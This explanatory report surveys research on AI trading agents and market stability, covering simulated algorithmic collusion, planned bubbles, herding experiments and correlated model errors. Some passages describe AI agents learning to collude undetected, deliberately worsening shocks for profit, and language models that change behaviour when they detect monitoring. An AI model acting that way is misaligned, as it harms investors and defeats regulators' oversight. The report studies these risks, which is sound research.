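The programs come to collude in one of two ways, depending on the market. When noise traders' orders are small and the slow investors respond weakly to the price, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. They keep their orders small as long as the price stays near the level that small orders would produce. If it moves well beyond that level, they all trade aggressively, which cuts everyone's profits. In the example, a program that cheats gains 2,250 dollars once but loses 2,000 in each later round of full competition, so two such rounds make cheating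 unprofitable. With ten speculators instead of two, it would take four rounds, because a cheating program gains more and has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose. This fits Dou and colleagues' mathematical result that collusion by price trigger gets stronger as the number of speculators falls.

They also proved that this strategy cannot work, even for perfectly rational traders, when noise trading is heavy or prices are efficient. Colluders must be able to infer from the price what the others are doing, without their own orders moving the price so much that their profit disappears. These two conditions cannot both hold in such markets.

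The programs collude in those markets anyway, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose one of the two programs in the example expects 20,000 dollars from buying 4,000 shares and 18,000 from buying 3,000, with the other program buying 3,000. It places the larger order, and noise traders happen to buy 10,000 shares in the same round. The price goes to 117, and the program loses 20,000 dollars. If α is 0.1, and leaving out future profits, its new estimate for the larger order is

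0.9 × 20,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 16,000 dollars.

The program now chooses the smaller order. Since it updates only the estimates for orders it places, it may never correct a low estimate that came from bad luck. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the lucky order and later results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck can hit small orders too, but it costs more on large ones, so the programs drop large orders more often. Once all of them have, they earn more than they would by competing.

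Dou and colleagues call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Goldstein reports that the programs colluded when noise was low or high, but not in between.

Either way, prices carry less information. In the example, competing speculators would raise the price by 8 dollars, two-thirds of the way to the true value. An outsider who expected prices to move by two-thirds, but didn't know about the collusion, would see a rise of 6 dollars and conclude that the share was worth 109 dollars instead of 112. The market also becomes less liquid. The slow investors bear most of the cost when the programs use price triggers, and the noise traders bear most of it when the learning flaw causes the collusion.

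In this first model, the colluding programs underreact to what they know, which is nearly the opposite of what Adrian fears, and no crash occurs. The model suggests that collusion could still leave a market less able to absorb selling by others. When the price crosses the trigger, every program starts trading aggressively at once. An investigator could easily mistake that for a parallel reaction, although in the model it brings the price closer to the true value.

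### How programs that plan create a bubble

A later model by the same three economists comes closer to describing a crash. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes programs that can plan, calculating how a trade today will change the market they face tomorrow. The model replaces the slow investors with positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

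The table shows one simplified cycle with invented numbers. Good news has just raised the true value of a share from 100 to 104 dollars, and only the speculators know about it. As before, every 1,000 shares move the price by a dollar.

| Step | Who trades | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculators buy 6,000 shares | 100 to 106 |
| 2 | Feedback investors see the rise and buy 6,000 | 106 to 112 |
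| 3 | Arbitrageurs bet on a fall by selling 2,000 borrowed shares, which is all they can afford | 112 to 110 |
| 4 | Speculators sell their 6,000 | 110 to 104 |
| 5 | Feedback investors see the fall and sell their 6,000 | 104 to 98 |
| 6 | Arbitrageurs buy back 2,000 to return the borrowed shares | 98 to 100 |
| 7 | Speculators buy 4,000 | 100 to 104 |

The speculators pay an average of 103 dollars a share in step 1 and receive 107 in step 4, a profit of 24,000 dollars. If they had bought only until the price reached the true value, they would have made 8,000. The feedback investors lose 48,000, half to the speculators and half to the arbitrageurs. The price falls by an eighth, from 112 to 98, after news that justified a rise of 4 dollars. In the simulation that Goldstein describes, the price overshoots the true value and then returns to it. The price dips below 104 in the table because the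 table uses simple numbers.

The same scheme works in reverse. After bad news, speculators can sell until the feedback investors join in, then buy back when the price is too low. This would look much like a flash crash, with a deep fall and a rebound. But a round in the model has no fixed length, so the results do not show whether such a cycle would take minutes or months.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than agreeing to trade less, and Dou identifies two obstacles. When the price is 110, each speculator does best by selling before the others, because the first share sells for 110 and the last for 104. If everybody expects this, the plan fails. The threat of punishment is also weak, because if somebody cheats early, no large bubble forms and the others have little to take away from the cheat.

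The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. Their rules build on the price triggers of the earlier model but are more complicated. They converged on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong. Goldstein attributes this behavior to planning, since programs that only reacted to past results behaved differently. He thinks regulators may have more reason to worry about this result than about the earlier one, because prices become more volatile as well as less informative.

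Real markets have plenty of positive-feedback investors, such as the portfolio insurers of 1987 and anybody with a stop-loss order. Traders exploited the insurers by selling ahead of them, and the agents with volatility targets in Kohli's simulation would be easy to exploit in the same way. Manipulation and parallel reaction are not really rival dangers, because the more people let AI manage their savings by similar automatic rules, the more a strategic trader has to gain by setting those rules off.

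### Agents that can read people

A human manipulator can give himself away, as Sarao eventually did, but Brunnermeier's argument about asymmetric understanding in his Jackson Hole paper implies that an AI manipulator might not. He begins with a March 2016 game of Go, a board game, between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move for a mistake, but it helped to win the game, and people saw why only later.

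Economists usually assume that traders know different things but think in the same terms. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise next, but each knows what the other means by a rise. They can learn some of what the other knows by talking or by studying each other's trades. Neither method helps people who lack the concepts to follow an AI agent's rule, and Brunnermeier argues that they would systematically misread it. The agents can interpret people's behavior because they train on an enormous amount of what people have written about themselves. People have nothing comparable to learn from, since an agent's rule is a huge set of numbers produced by training, and its explanation of a decision may not describe the actual cause.

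Brunnermeier is concerned about things that are both unexplained and strategic, so that their past behaviour is a poor guide to the future. People do manage without full explanations of things that are not strategic. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, but its effects did not change when somebody studied it.

Prices would be harder to interpret if AI agents with unreadable rules did most of the trading. An investor who sees a share jump can normally work out roughly what others have learned, as long as he knows how they usually respond to news. With these agents, the same jump could mean that they had reacted cautiously to very good news or aggressively to slightly good news. People would also hesitate to buy during a fall they could not explain, which would remove some of the buyers who usually end a crash. Brunnermeier adds that agents that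 colluded in ways nobody could explain might drive up prices and then sell without being detected.

Central banks face a similar problem. They look at bond prices to learn what investors expect, but those prices already include investors' guesses about the central bank. To learn anything new, a central bank has to separate out those guesses, which requires knowing how investors form them. It would lose this knowledge if AI agents it couldn't understand set the prices, while the agents could study every speech and set of minutes it had ever published. Brunnermeier thinks that large traders could even arrange their positions so that the bank had to rescue them, and that it would realise this only afterwards. A central bank that feared this might reveal less, which would make its own signals less informative too.

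Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and he thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at Jackson Hole found the paper useful for framing the question but were paying more attention to more immediate problems.

His Go example also shows the limits of the idea. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself as often as its makers like, whereas a market changes constantly and nobody can replay it. Commentators eventually understood the thirty-seventh move, so that asymmetry did not last.

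Brunnermeier cites work on collusion by Dou and his colleagues, but their simulations don't provide evidence for asymmetric understanding either. Dou and his colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and transparent. A researcher can open a program's table, see which orders it has dropped and trace the reason. The simulations show that programs can collude even when researchers can see how they work. More opaque systems might also collude and be harder to catch, but that is an extrapolation.

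### Hall's two imaginary traders

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England had distinguished between the two kinds of danger in his May 2024 speech. He imagined two trading systems built on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI.

"Val" estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from that estimate. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave. The market becomes more efficient, but perhaps also more brittle. Hall expected that firms would eventually agree on the best way to build such a system and would then have little reason to pay for a different one. He compared this with LTCM, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It had many imitators, and it nearly collapsed in 1998 when the market changed. The danger from Val is much the same as the one Adrian warns about, in which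 many AI systems react at once.

"Flo" studies the other traders. If a share is already cheap but somebody still has to sell a lot of it, Val buys and Flo sells. Hall drew on an earlier version of the paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which some groups of programs earned almost as much as a full cartel. He expected systems like Flo to collude simply because collusion is profitable when the same traders meet repeatedly. He also raised the possibility, not included in the first Dou model, that Flo might learn that it earns most in unstable markets. It would then have an incentive to make any shock worse, which nobody would notice on an ordinary day.

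Flo's owner asks only for profit, and the harmful strategy follows from that goal. Hall noted that human traders are already tempted to use such strategies, which is why laws against market abuse exist. He hoped that firms could train systems like Flo to respect the rules, but said they would need to check that a system valued compliance itself and was not merely avoiding detection.

Hall stressed in 2024 that he was describing future systems, not anything he saw in the market. In November 2026 he warned about collusive behaviour by autonomous trading agents as well as volatility and liquidity, Jakubowski reported. In its assessment that month, the Financial Policy Committee considered AI agents that interact across institutions as well as those that react in parallel, according to Business Quarter.

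### Has anybody seen this in a real market?

Nobody has documented AI programs colluding on their own in a financial market, or creating a bubble in one. Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, remarked that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour, but he was not reporting the result of an investigation. The evidence consists of mathematical proofs that collusion can be stable under certain conditions, and simulations in which simple programs end up colluding. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept.

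The best evidence that algorithms can learn to collude outside a laboratory comes from petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites research on Germany, where profit margins rose gradually over about two years after many stations adopted pricing algorithms. But a petrol station has only a few neighbours, which rarely change and post their prices in public. A trader faces far more rivals and cannot see who they are, and the market may change before a slow-learning algorithm has finished learning.

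Q-learning's weakness is that it is slow, since it has to estimate the value of every order in every situation separately. A program cannot learn to collude while its rivals are still trying orders at random, because nobody is punishing cheats yet. Newer methods may be faster. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early experiments, reports that a version of Q-learning with a neural network seemed to learn collusion more quickly, though it earned less in the end. Language models start with much knowledge about markets and may not need a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pricing agents built on such models also came to set prices above competitive levels without instructions to collude, though they were pricing products, not trading shares. But for investors, Brunnermeier cites evidence that language models behaved less alike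 than Q-learning programs and coordinated less well.

Another doubt concerns the design of the simulated markets. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out that such models usually have one group of dealers set prices. In modern markets almost anybody can post offers to buy and sell, and the same firm may supply liquidity one minute and speculate the next. It is unclear whether a small group of informed programs could keep their extra profits when so many others can compete for them.

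Goldstein argues that simulations with AI are more trustworthy than experiments with people, who may behave differently in a laboratory, because algorithms do not distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is true of a program that consists of a table of numbers, but it is less safe to assume of language models, since Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some of them changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring. Goldstein's argument also does not address the possibility that an artificial market misleads even when the programs in it behave exactly as they would in a real one. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) mentions early theoretical work suggesting that human traders may keep an advantage over AI in many cases. His paper explains that people may have sources of information that algorithms lack.

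Still, the lack of real cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with and without them. Regulators who suspect collusion have traditionally looked for messages or other signs of intent, and programs that learn to hold back would leave none. If this kind of collusion already exists on a modest scale, it may have gone undetected.

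### Would a variety of models help?

People who worry about strategic AI agree with Adrian that opacity makes problems harder to detect and that similar systems can be dangerous. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* adds that a market of naive traders can produce sensible prices as long as their mistakes are independent, but similar agents' mistakes may not be. Dou and colleagues say that using the same algorithms makes collusion easier.

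This case differs from Adrian's account on how much a variety of models would help. Using different models directly reduces parallel reactions, though only up to a point. Collusion by price trigger depends less on the programs being alike. They have to see the same price and gain from the same restraint, but they can work differently inside. Dou and colleagues used the same algorithm for every program in their simulations, and they write that this was helpful "though not necessary".

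Variety should work better against collusion that comes from the learning flaw, since a better program can profit by placing the large orders that the others have wrongly dropped. The 2021 review describes such an experiment, in which the faster learner exploited the slower one and the two did not collude. But the programs may not stay different. When Dou and colleagues let programs choose how sophisticated their learning should be, the programs tended to settle on less advanced versions, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. If one upgrades, the others have to follow, and they all lose the extra profits. Real firms might not show the same restraint, because they also compete for clients and staff.

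Variety among manipulators would not help against a single agent like Flo that was large enough to move prices by itself. The danger then depends on how many other investors follow the price. The planning programs created bubbles when feedback trading was strong, so a market in which investors sell at different thresholds and on different days would give them less to exploit. Kohli found that varying the rules and slowing the trades reduced unplanned falls. The same changes might also make it less profitable to cause a fall on purpose, though Kohli's simulation contained no agent that tried.

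## Do separate AI systems make the same trades?

People who fear that AI traders will sell together and people who expect markets to cope disagree first about how closely the trades of separate AI systems resemble one another. Researchers can measure this resemblance, which is the correlation ρ in the formula for combined order flow. Since 2025 several groups have given language models money to invest, nearly always imaginary, and compared their choices. In one experiment the models paid less attention to other traders than people do, and in another nearly all of them sold on the same headline. These results are compatible because traders who ignore each other may still respond alike to the same news.

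### A game about following the crowd

Lisa Cook's remark that AI agents copy others less than people do is based on an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the game, an asset starts trading at 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private signal, which is white 70 per cent of the time if the value is 100 and blue 70 per cent of the time if it is 0. Traders also see the price and all the earlier trades. They take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each must say in advance what they would do on either colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the signal. One who would buy on both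 colours after most of the others have bought is herding in the strict sense.

When everybody knows that the asset's value has changed, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and following the signal is always most profitable. Hansen and Lee also used a version in which the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance of a change. The price then rises too slowly after a run of purchases, and buying with the crowd can be profitable.

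Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions of eight rounds in each version. The table gives percentages of decisions, averaged across the four models.

| Decision | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, event certain | 46 | 61 |
| Follow the signal, event uncertain | 51 | 97 |
| Same trade on either colour, event certain | 19 | 9 |
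| Same trade on either colour, event uncertain | 12 | 0 |

When a model made the same trade whichever colour it saw, it traded against the crowd, so none of the models herded. But they varied widely around the average. When the event was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 did so 71 per cent of the time. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 followed theirs only 38 and 37 per cent of the time, mostly because they followed one colour and did not trade on the other.

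The models avoided following the crowd largely because they left other traders' decisions out of their calculations. In one session of the uncertain version, four traders had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But a trader with a signal knows that something has happened and that nearly all the others have signals too, so each purchase should multiply the odds of a high value by about 2.3. With three more purchases than sales, the odds are about 11.5 to 1 before the trader's own signal, 27 to 1 with a white signal and 5 to 1 with a blue one. The asset is therefore worth about 96 on white or 83 on blue, and the trader should buy either way because both values are above the price.

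After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would pay, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions. A bank would probably tune its system for profit too, so the zero rate of herding in the basic experiment may not hold in practice. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. They followed the signal 99 per cent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51 per cent when the colours were reversed.

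### Three models read the same news

In Hansen and Lee's game, a computer draws a separate signal for each trader, whereas in a real market many systems receive the same news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three more recent models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, the same 108 market situations three times each, for 324 answers per model. In each situation, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, and the price had moved by up to 6 per cent either way in five minutes. Half of the situations also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

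Luna sold in 77 per cent of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. None of them had information about other traders' actions, so they could not have copied them.

Without the headline, the models differed a lot. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. The models' responses to alarming news were therefore far more alike than their responses to falling prices. Bouveret and colleagues found that flash events usually happen without significant news. In such a fall, DeepSeek might sell to Gemini while Luna did nothing.

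Wang and Saxena also replayed old hoaxes, including the 2013 message about explosions at the White House. DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of cases and Gemini in 96 per cent. Luna nearly always held, usually because the report needed confirmation. When the message named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. Gemini seems to have relied on recall of the event rather than an assessment of the claim, and recall would not help with a new hoax. All three models sold every time on a fake press release that had caused Emulex's shares to plunge in 2000.

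Wang and Saxena did not give people the same test, so their experiment shows that models respond alike, but not that they respond more alike than people do. Many investors would also sell on news of an SEC investigation. The models had to respond immediately with an order to buy, sell or hold, and could not look for a second source.

### Ten agents and one headline

A small example connects these two experiments. Ten agents trade an asset worth either 0 or 100 without communicating. Its true value is 100. Suppose first that each agent does its own research, which has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right. On average, seven buy and three sell. The chance that all ten sell is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

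Now suppose all ten agents instead read the same headline, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, and interpret it the same way. The chance that all ten sell is now 30 per cent, although each agent's information is as good as before and none has copied another. If a researcher showed each agent a long list of earlier purchases, it would still sell on the headline, so the researcher would record no herding even though ten sell orders had arrived together.

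Economists call this spurious herding. Hansen and Lee mention the term but set it aside because they were studying imitation. Their game cannot detect spurious herding because it gives the traders separate signals.

The results suggest that models could act more uniformly than people when they share a signal. If everyone in the uncertain version had received the same blue signal, at least 97 per cent of the models' decisions would have been sales, since the models followed their signals at least that often. Among the professionals, the share would have been between 51 and 83 per cent, because at least 17 per cent of their decisions were to do nothing or to buy on blue. Ignoring the crowd protects a market only if traders have different information. When they all have the same information, people's hesitation and mistakes help because fewer of them sell.

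### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the ten agents run on different models, they might interpret the headline differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often different models make the same mistakes, though not in finance. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

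Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison because some wrong answers are tempting to everybody. Students taking the same test would also make many of the same mistakes.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran an experiment closer to trading. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true, with 50 questions in each trial. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number of traders, the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. Their market was right 68 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy. When the researchers compared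 Llama with Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4, which are similar in size, the correlation averaged 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. Mixing models therefore reduced the correlation, but much of it remained.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to preference training, in which developers teach a model to favour the answers that people or other judges rate higher. In the Tulu 3 family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Developers use such training widely, so competing models could become similar without sharing any code. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as a skeptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing their accuracy. But the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably exaggerates how often models get the same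 questions wrong.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation between trades directly. They gave 64 invented market situations, five times each, to seven models from a list ranging from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. Averaging over many models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. Averaging just two independent models would reduce it by about as much. The result implies an average correlation of just under 0.5, close to what Kohli assumed for the view common to all AI models.

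The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no clear difference. If this holds, firms that each buy the best model available will become more alike even if they buy from different companies. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. The remainder also includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, so a correlation in it does not prove that the models share a mistake.

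Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market, one model at a time, together with traders who bought and sold at random. Agreement helped when the models had good information. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, every agent read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the agents followed instructions.

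### Are people any more varied?

Some experiments support Danielsson's assumption that people differ more from one another than AI models do. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a classic laboratory market in which traders know what an asset is worth, but human traders often bid the price far above that and then cause a crash. In the markets with a single model, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the traders were 20 copies with the same instructions, and they did not know who the others were. Henning and colleagues found that the models' strategies varied less than people's and that the models did not reliably produce large bubbles. The market was calmer because the models shared a sensible estimate of the asset's value.

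People may also differ on purpose. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, reports a test by Ballestero and colleagues in which models and people played coordination games. When the rules rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, people did so, but the models' choices stayed as similar as before. This casts doubt on the idea that the profit from trading differently will weaken a monoculture. An AI agent may not pursue that profit unless its owner tells it to.

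Other experiments show that models can trade very differently from one another. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide range of behavior among different language models in a laboratory market with six agents and fifty periods. Instructions can also make agents trade differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book and told the agents to act as value investors, speculators, market makers or followers of price trends. They kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Firms that share a model could therefore trade in opposite directions, although Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike to particular market conditions.

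### Copying and common causes on live prices

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether traders are copying each other or independently reacting in the same way, because traders who talk to each other usually read the same news too. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by keeping some agents isolated. From 1 to 9 October 2026, they ran 200 agents on live prices, each with 100,000 dollars of imaginary money. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, in groups of ten. Each model had one group whose members had no contact and four whose members could read each other's messages or notes. Every agent's goal was to outperform SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large American companies.

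All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, including the ten in isolation. Five of the isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second of the market's opening. This is a nearly pure case of parallel reaction, though the agents were buying instead of selling. Only five of the ten isolated DeepSeek agents and two of the ten isolated Grok agents bought the share. The isolated agents' portfolios also differed more than the TSMC purchases suggest. Any two isolated Opus agents had on average 18 per cent of their money in the same holdings outside SPY, compared with 14 per cent for DeepSeek and 8 per cent for Grok.

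Contact between members increased the overlap in their stocks in some groups. It rose to between 30 and 40 per cent in DeepSeek's groups with contact, and to between 20 and 44 per cent in the three Grok groups with a message board. Overlap stayed low, at 11 per cent, in the Grok group that shared notes, where at least five members wrote that their peers' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them. Two of the Opus groups with contact had slightly less overlap than the isolated Opus group.

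Fayaz and colleagues tested for copying directly by using the order in which their system started the agents each morning. They compared agents that started late enough to see a groupmate's new message with agents that started at the same time as the groupmate and could not see it. Seeing the message made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to repeat an eight-word phrase from it. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points, but the data were consistent with anything from −4.1 to 9.3, so there was no clear sign that agents copied trades within hours, as they did with words.

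Rules spread more slowly. Over two afternoons, all ten agents in one Opus group moved their stop-loss orders for TSMC to between 438 and 442 dollars, and eight of them chose exactly 440. If the price had fallen to that range, the orders would have turned into sales at almost the same moment. Members of the same group also staggered their selling prices to avoid all selling at once, which shows that agents can notice the danger.

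Agents that could communicate sold together more often. In their groups, between 40 and 91 per cent of sales came within half an hour of a groupmate's sale of the same stock, compared with 14 to 53 per cent in the isolated groups. Contact therefore seems to make agents' trades more alike than common news and common models already do. But half an hour is long compared with a flash crash, and the agents' shared morning schedule explains some of the overlap in timing. The experiment covered one week with one group per combination, and all four models relied on the same set of research assistants. The imaginary orders moved no prices, so the experiment couldn't test whether one agent's sale would have set off the next.

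### A record with real money

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds trading agents, published a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. It covers a contest from late February to mid-March 2026 in which 3,505 accounts traded their users' own cryptocurrency. They report that every account ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, although users could adjust settings and write their own strategies. The agents chose among 12 memecoins, which are tokens whose prices depend mostly on jokes and attention.

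Of the 3,454 active accounts, 1,544 bought the same token within an hour on 1 March. Over the 21 days, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts, meaning the number of tokens held by both divided by the number held by either, rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

These figures have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence for Adrian's warning than they look. The accounts made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so some of the bursts of selling would have happened by chance. The contest regularly eliminated the weakest token, which left fewer tokens to choose from and would have raised the overlap by itself. Human traders also crowd into new memecoins. And 93 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods that contained both buying and selling, so thousands of agents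 on one model were still usually on both sides of the market.

The software around a model can also make agents behave alike. In the company's later project, where most agents used Qwen 3.7 Plus, the screen listed the three assets that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Two firms with different models could buy the same shares because they use the same data screen.

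The same model often makes different trades when given the same situation again. Barton and colleagues gave models the same 280 trading situations three times and required them to trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90 to 95 per cent. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) examined 91 simulated runs by six models. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random starting number, their returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Yet a median of 78 per cent of the return came from exposure to general market movements and broad investment styles, which many other investors share.

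This randomness probably does least to vary the agents' trades when markets are under stress, which is when variety would help most. On a quiet afternoon, a model may give several tokens similar probabilities, so chance decides between them and the agents' orders partly cancel. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that a report of an accounting investigation leaves much less to chance. Nobody has yet tested the same models in both conditions enough times to confirm this. If it is true, it is another reason to distrust correlations measured in calm markets.

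### What a decisive test would look like

The existing experiments don't settle the question. Their games are simple, and only the memecoin contest used large sums of real money. Researchers usually give every agent the same instructions, which makes the agents look more alike than those of competing firms would be. The models also go out of date quickly, and developers have replaced all four in Hansen and Lee's game. If Ross and colleagues are right that more capable models are more alike, old results may understate how alike current models are.

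A decisive test would give AI agents and human professionals the same task. It would vary whether traders can see each other's trades, to measure copying, and separately vary whether they receive the same news, to measure how alike their responses are. The agents would run on several current models, with the holdings, goals and risk limits of real firms. Their orders would have to move the price, and researchers would record the time of each order to a fraction of a second.

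The test would also need to cover both good and terrible days in the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress. Nor has any experiment tested whether stress makes their separate responses more alike. Adrian's warning would gain a lot of support if shared bad news made the agents' orders clearly more correlated than the professionals'. There would be less reason to worry if that difference disappeared once the agents had instructions as varied as those of real firms.

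Outages of AI models could provide a rougher test with real money. Hansen and Lee cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who used interruptions of ChatGPT to show that investors' use of it affects trading and market outcomes. A researcher with records of which accounts relied on which model could check whether accounts using the same model traded less alike while it was down and more alike when it returned. But few outages are likely to coincide with a market panic, so most of the evidence would again come from ordinary days.

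## How much trading AI does and how fast AI funds trade

If separate AI systems sell on the same bad news, the damage depends on how much of the selling comes from them. That danger may still be mostly in the future, but Adrian, citing IMF analysis, writes that some AI-based funds now "rebalance much faster than traditional strategies". This is his main evidence that AI has already changed how markets behave.

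### Where the claim about fast funds comes from

The analysis appears to come from the IMF's October 2024 chapter. IMF staff looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in which AI chooses the shares and periodically adjusts how much of each to hold, to try to beat a benchmark. They measured turnover, which is roughly the share of its holdings that a fund replaces in a year, and compared these funds with passive funds, which copy an index, and with two kinds of active fund. From 2019 to 2023 the AI-driven funds had much higher turnover than the others, and the gap grew.

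A typical active share fund replaces its holdings much less than once a year, while an AI-driven one does so about once a month, according to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024). In slides from May 2025, the IMF (2025) reported that AI-driven ETFs replace their holdings over 50 times as often as other active ETFs. The two statements are consistent if the other active funds replace about a quarter of their shares each year, since 12 times a year is 50 times 0.24.

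The gap is very large but comes from a small sample. All the AI-driven ETFs together managed less than 1 billion dollars, or under 0.003 per cent of the value of American shares, so one or two unusually active strategies could account for much of the difference.

Other AI funds trade less than funds with human managers. In a footnote, the IMF cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren of AI-powered mutual funds, which investors buy from the fund company instead of on an exchange. The study found that these funds did better than human-managed ones, partly because they had lower turnover. AI was associated with more trading in one kind of fund and less in another, which suggests that how much a fund trades depends more on its strategy than on its use of AI.

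Turnover is also a poor measure of speed. A fund that replaces all its shares on the first Monday of every month has a turnover of about 1,200 per cent, but it doesn't react to anything that happens between those dates. Another fund might hold the same shares for ten years but use a program that would sell them all within a second of a profit warning. The first fund would count as fast and the second as slow by the IMF's measure, although only the second could take part in a flash crash that happened between the first fund's trading days.

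### Three funds in March 2020

Adrian also writes that fast rebalancing amplifies price swings when many models respond to similar signals. The closest thing to evidence for this in the 2024 chapter is a chart of three AI-driven ETFs in the first half of 2020. Their turnover rose in March, when the pandemic hit markets. The IMF called this "some evidence" that such funds trade more in turmoil, and in a post published the same month as the chapter, it mentioned a "potential for increased herd-like selling".

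The chart shows gross turnover, which adds purchases and sales together, so it can't show whether funds were selling or herding. A fund that bought heavily while prices were falling would show the same rise as one that sold. The IMF also divided each fund's trades by its assets at the end of the month, so falling prices can raise turnover even if the fund trades no more than before. For example, a fund that trades 50 million dollars in a month has a turnover of 50 per cent if its assets stay at 100 million, but 59 per cent if they fall to 85 million by the end of the month.

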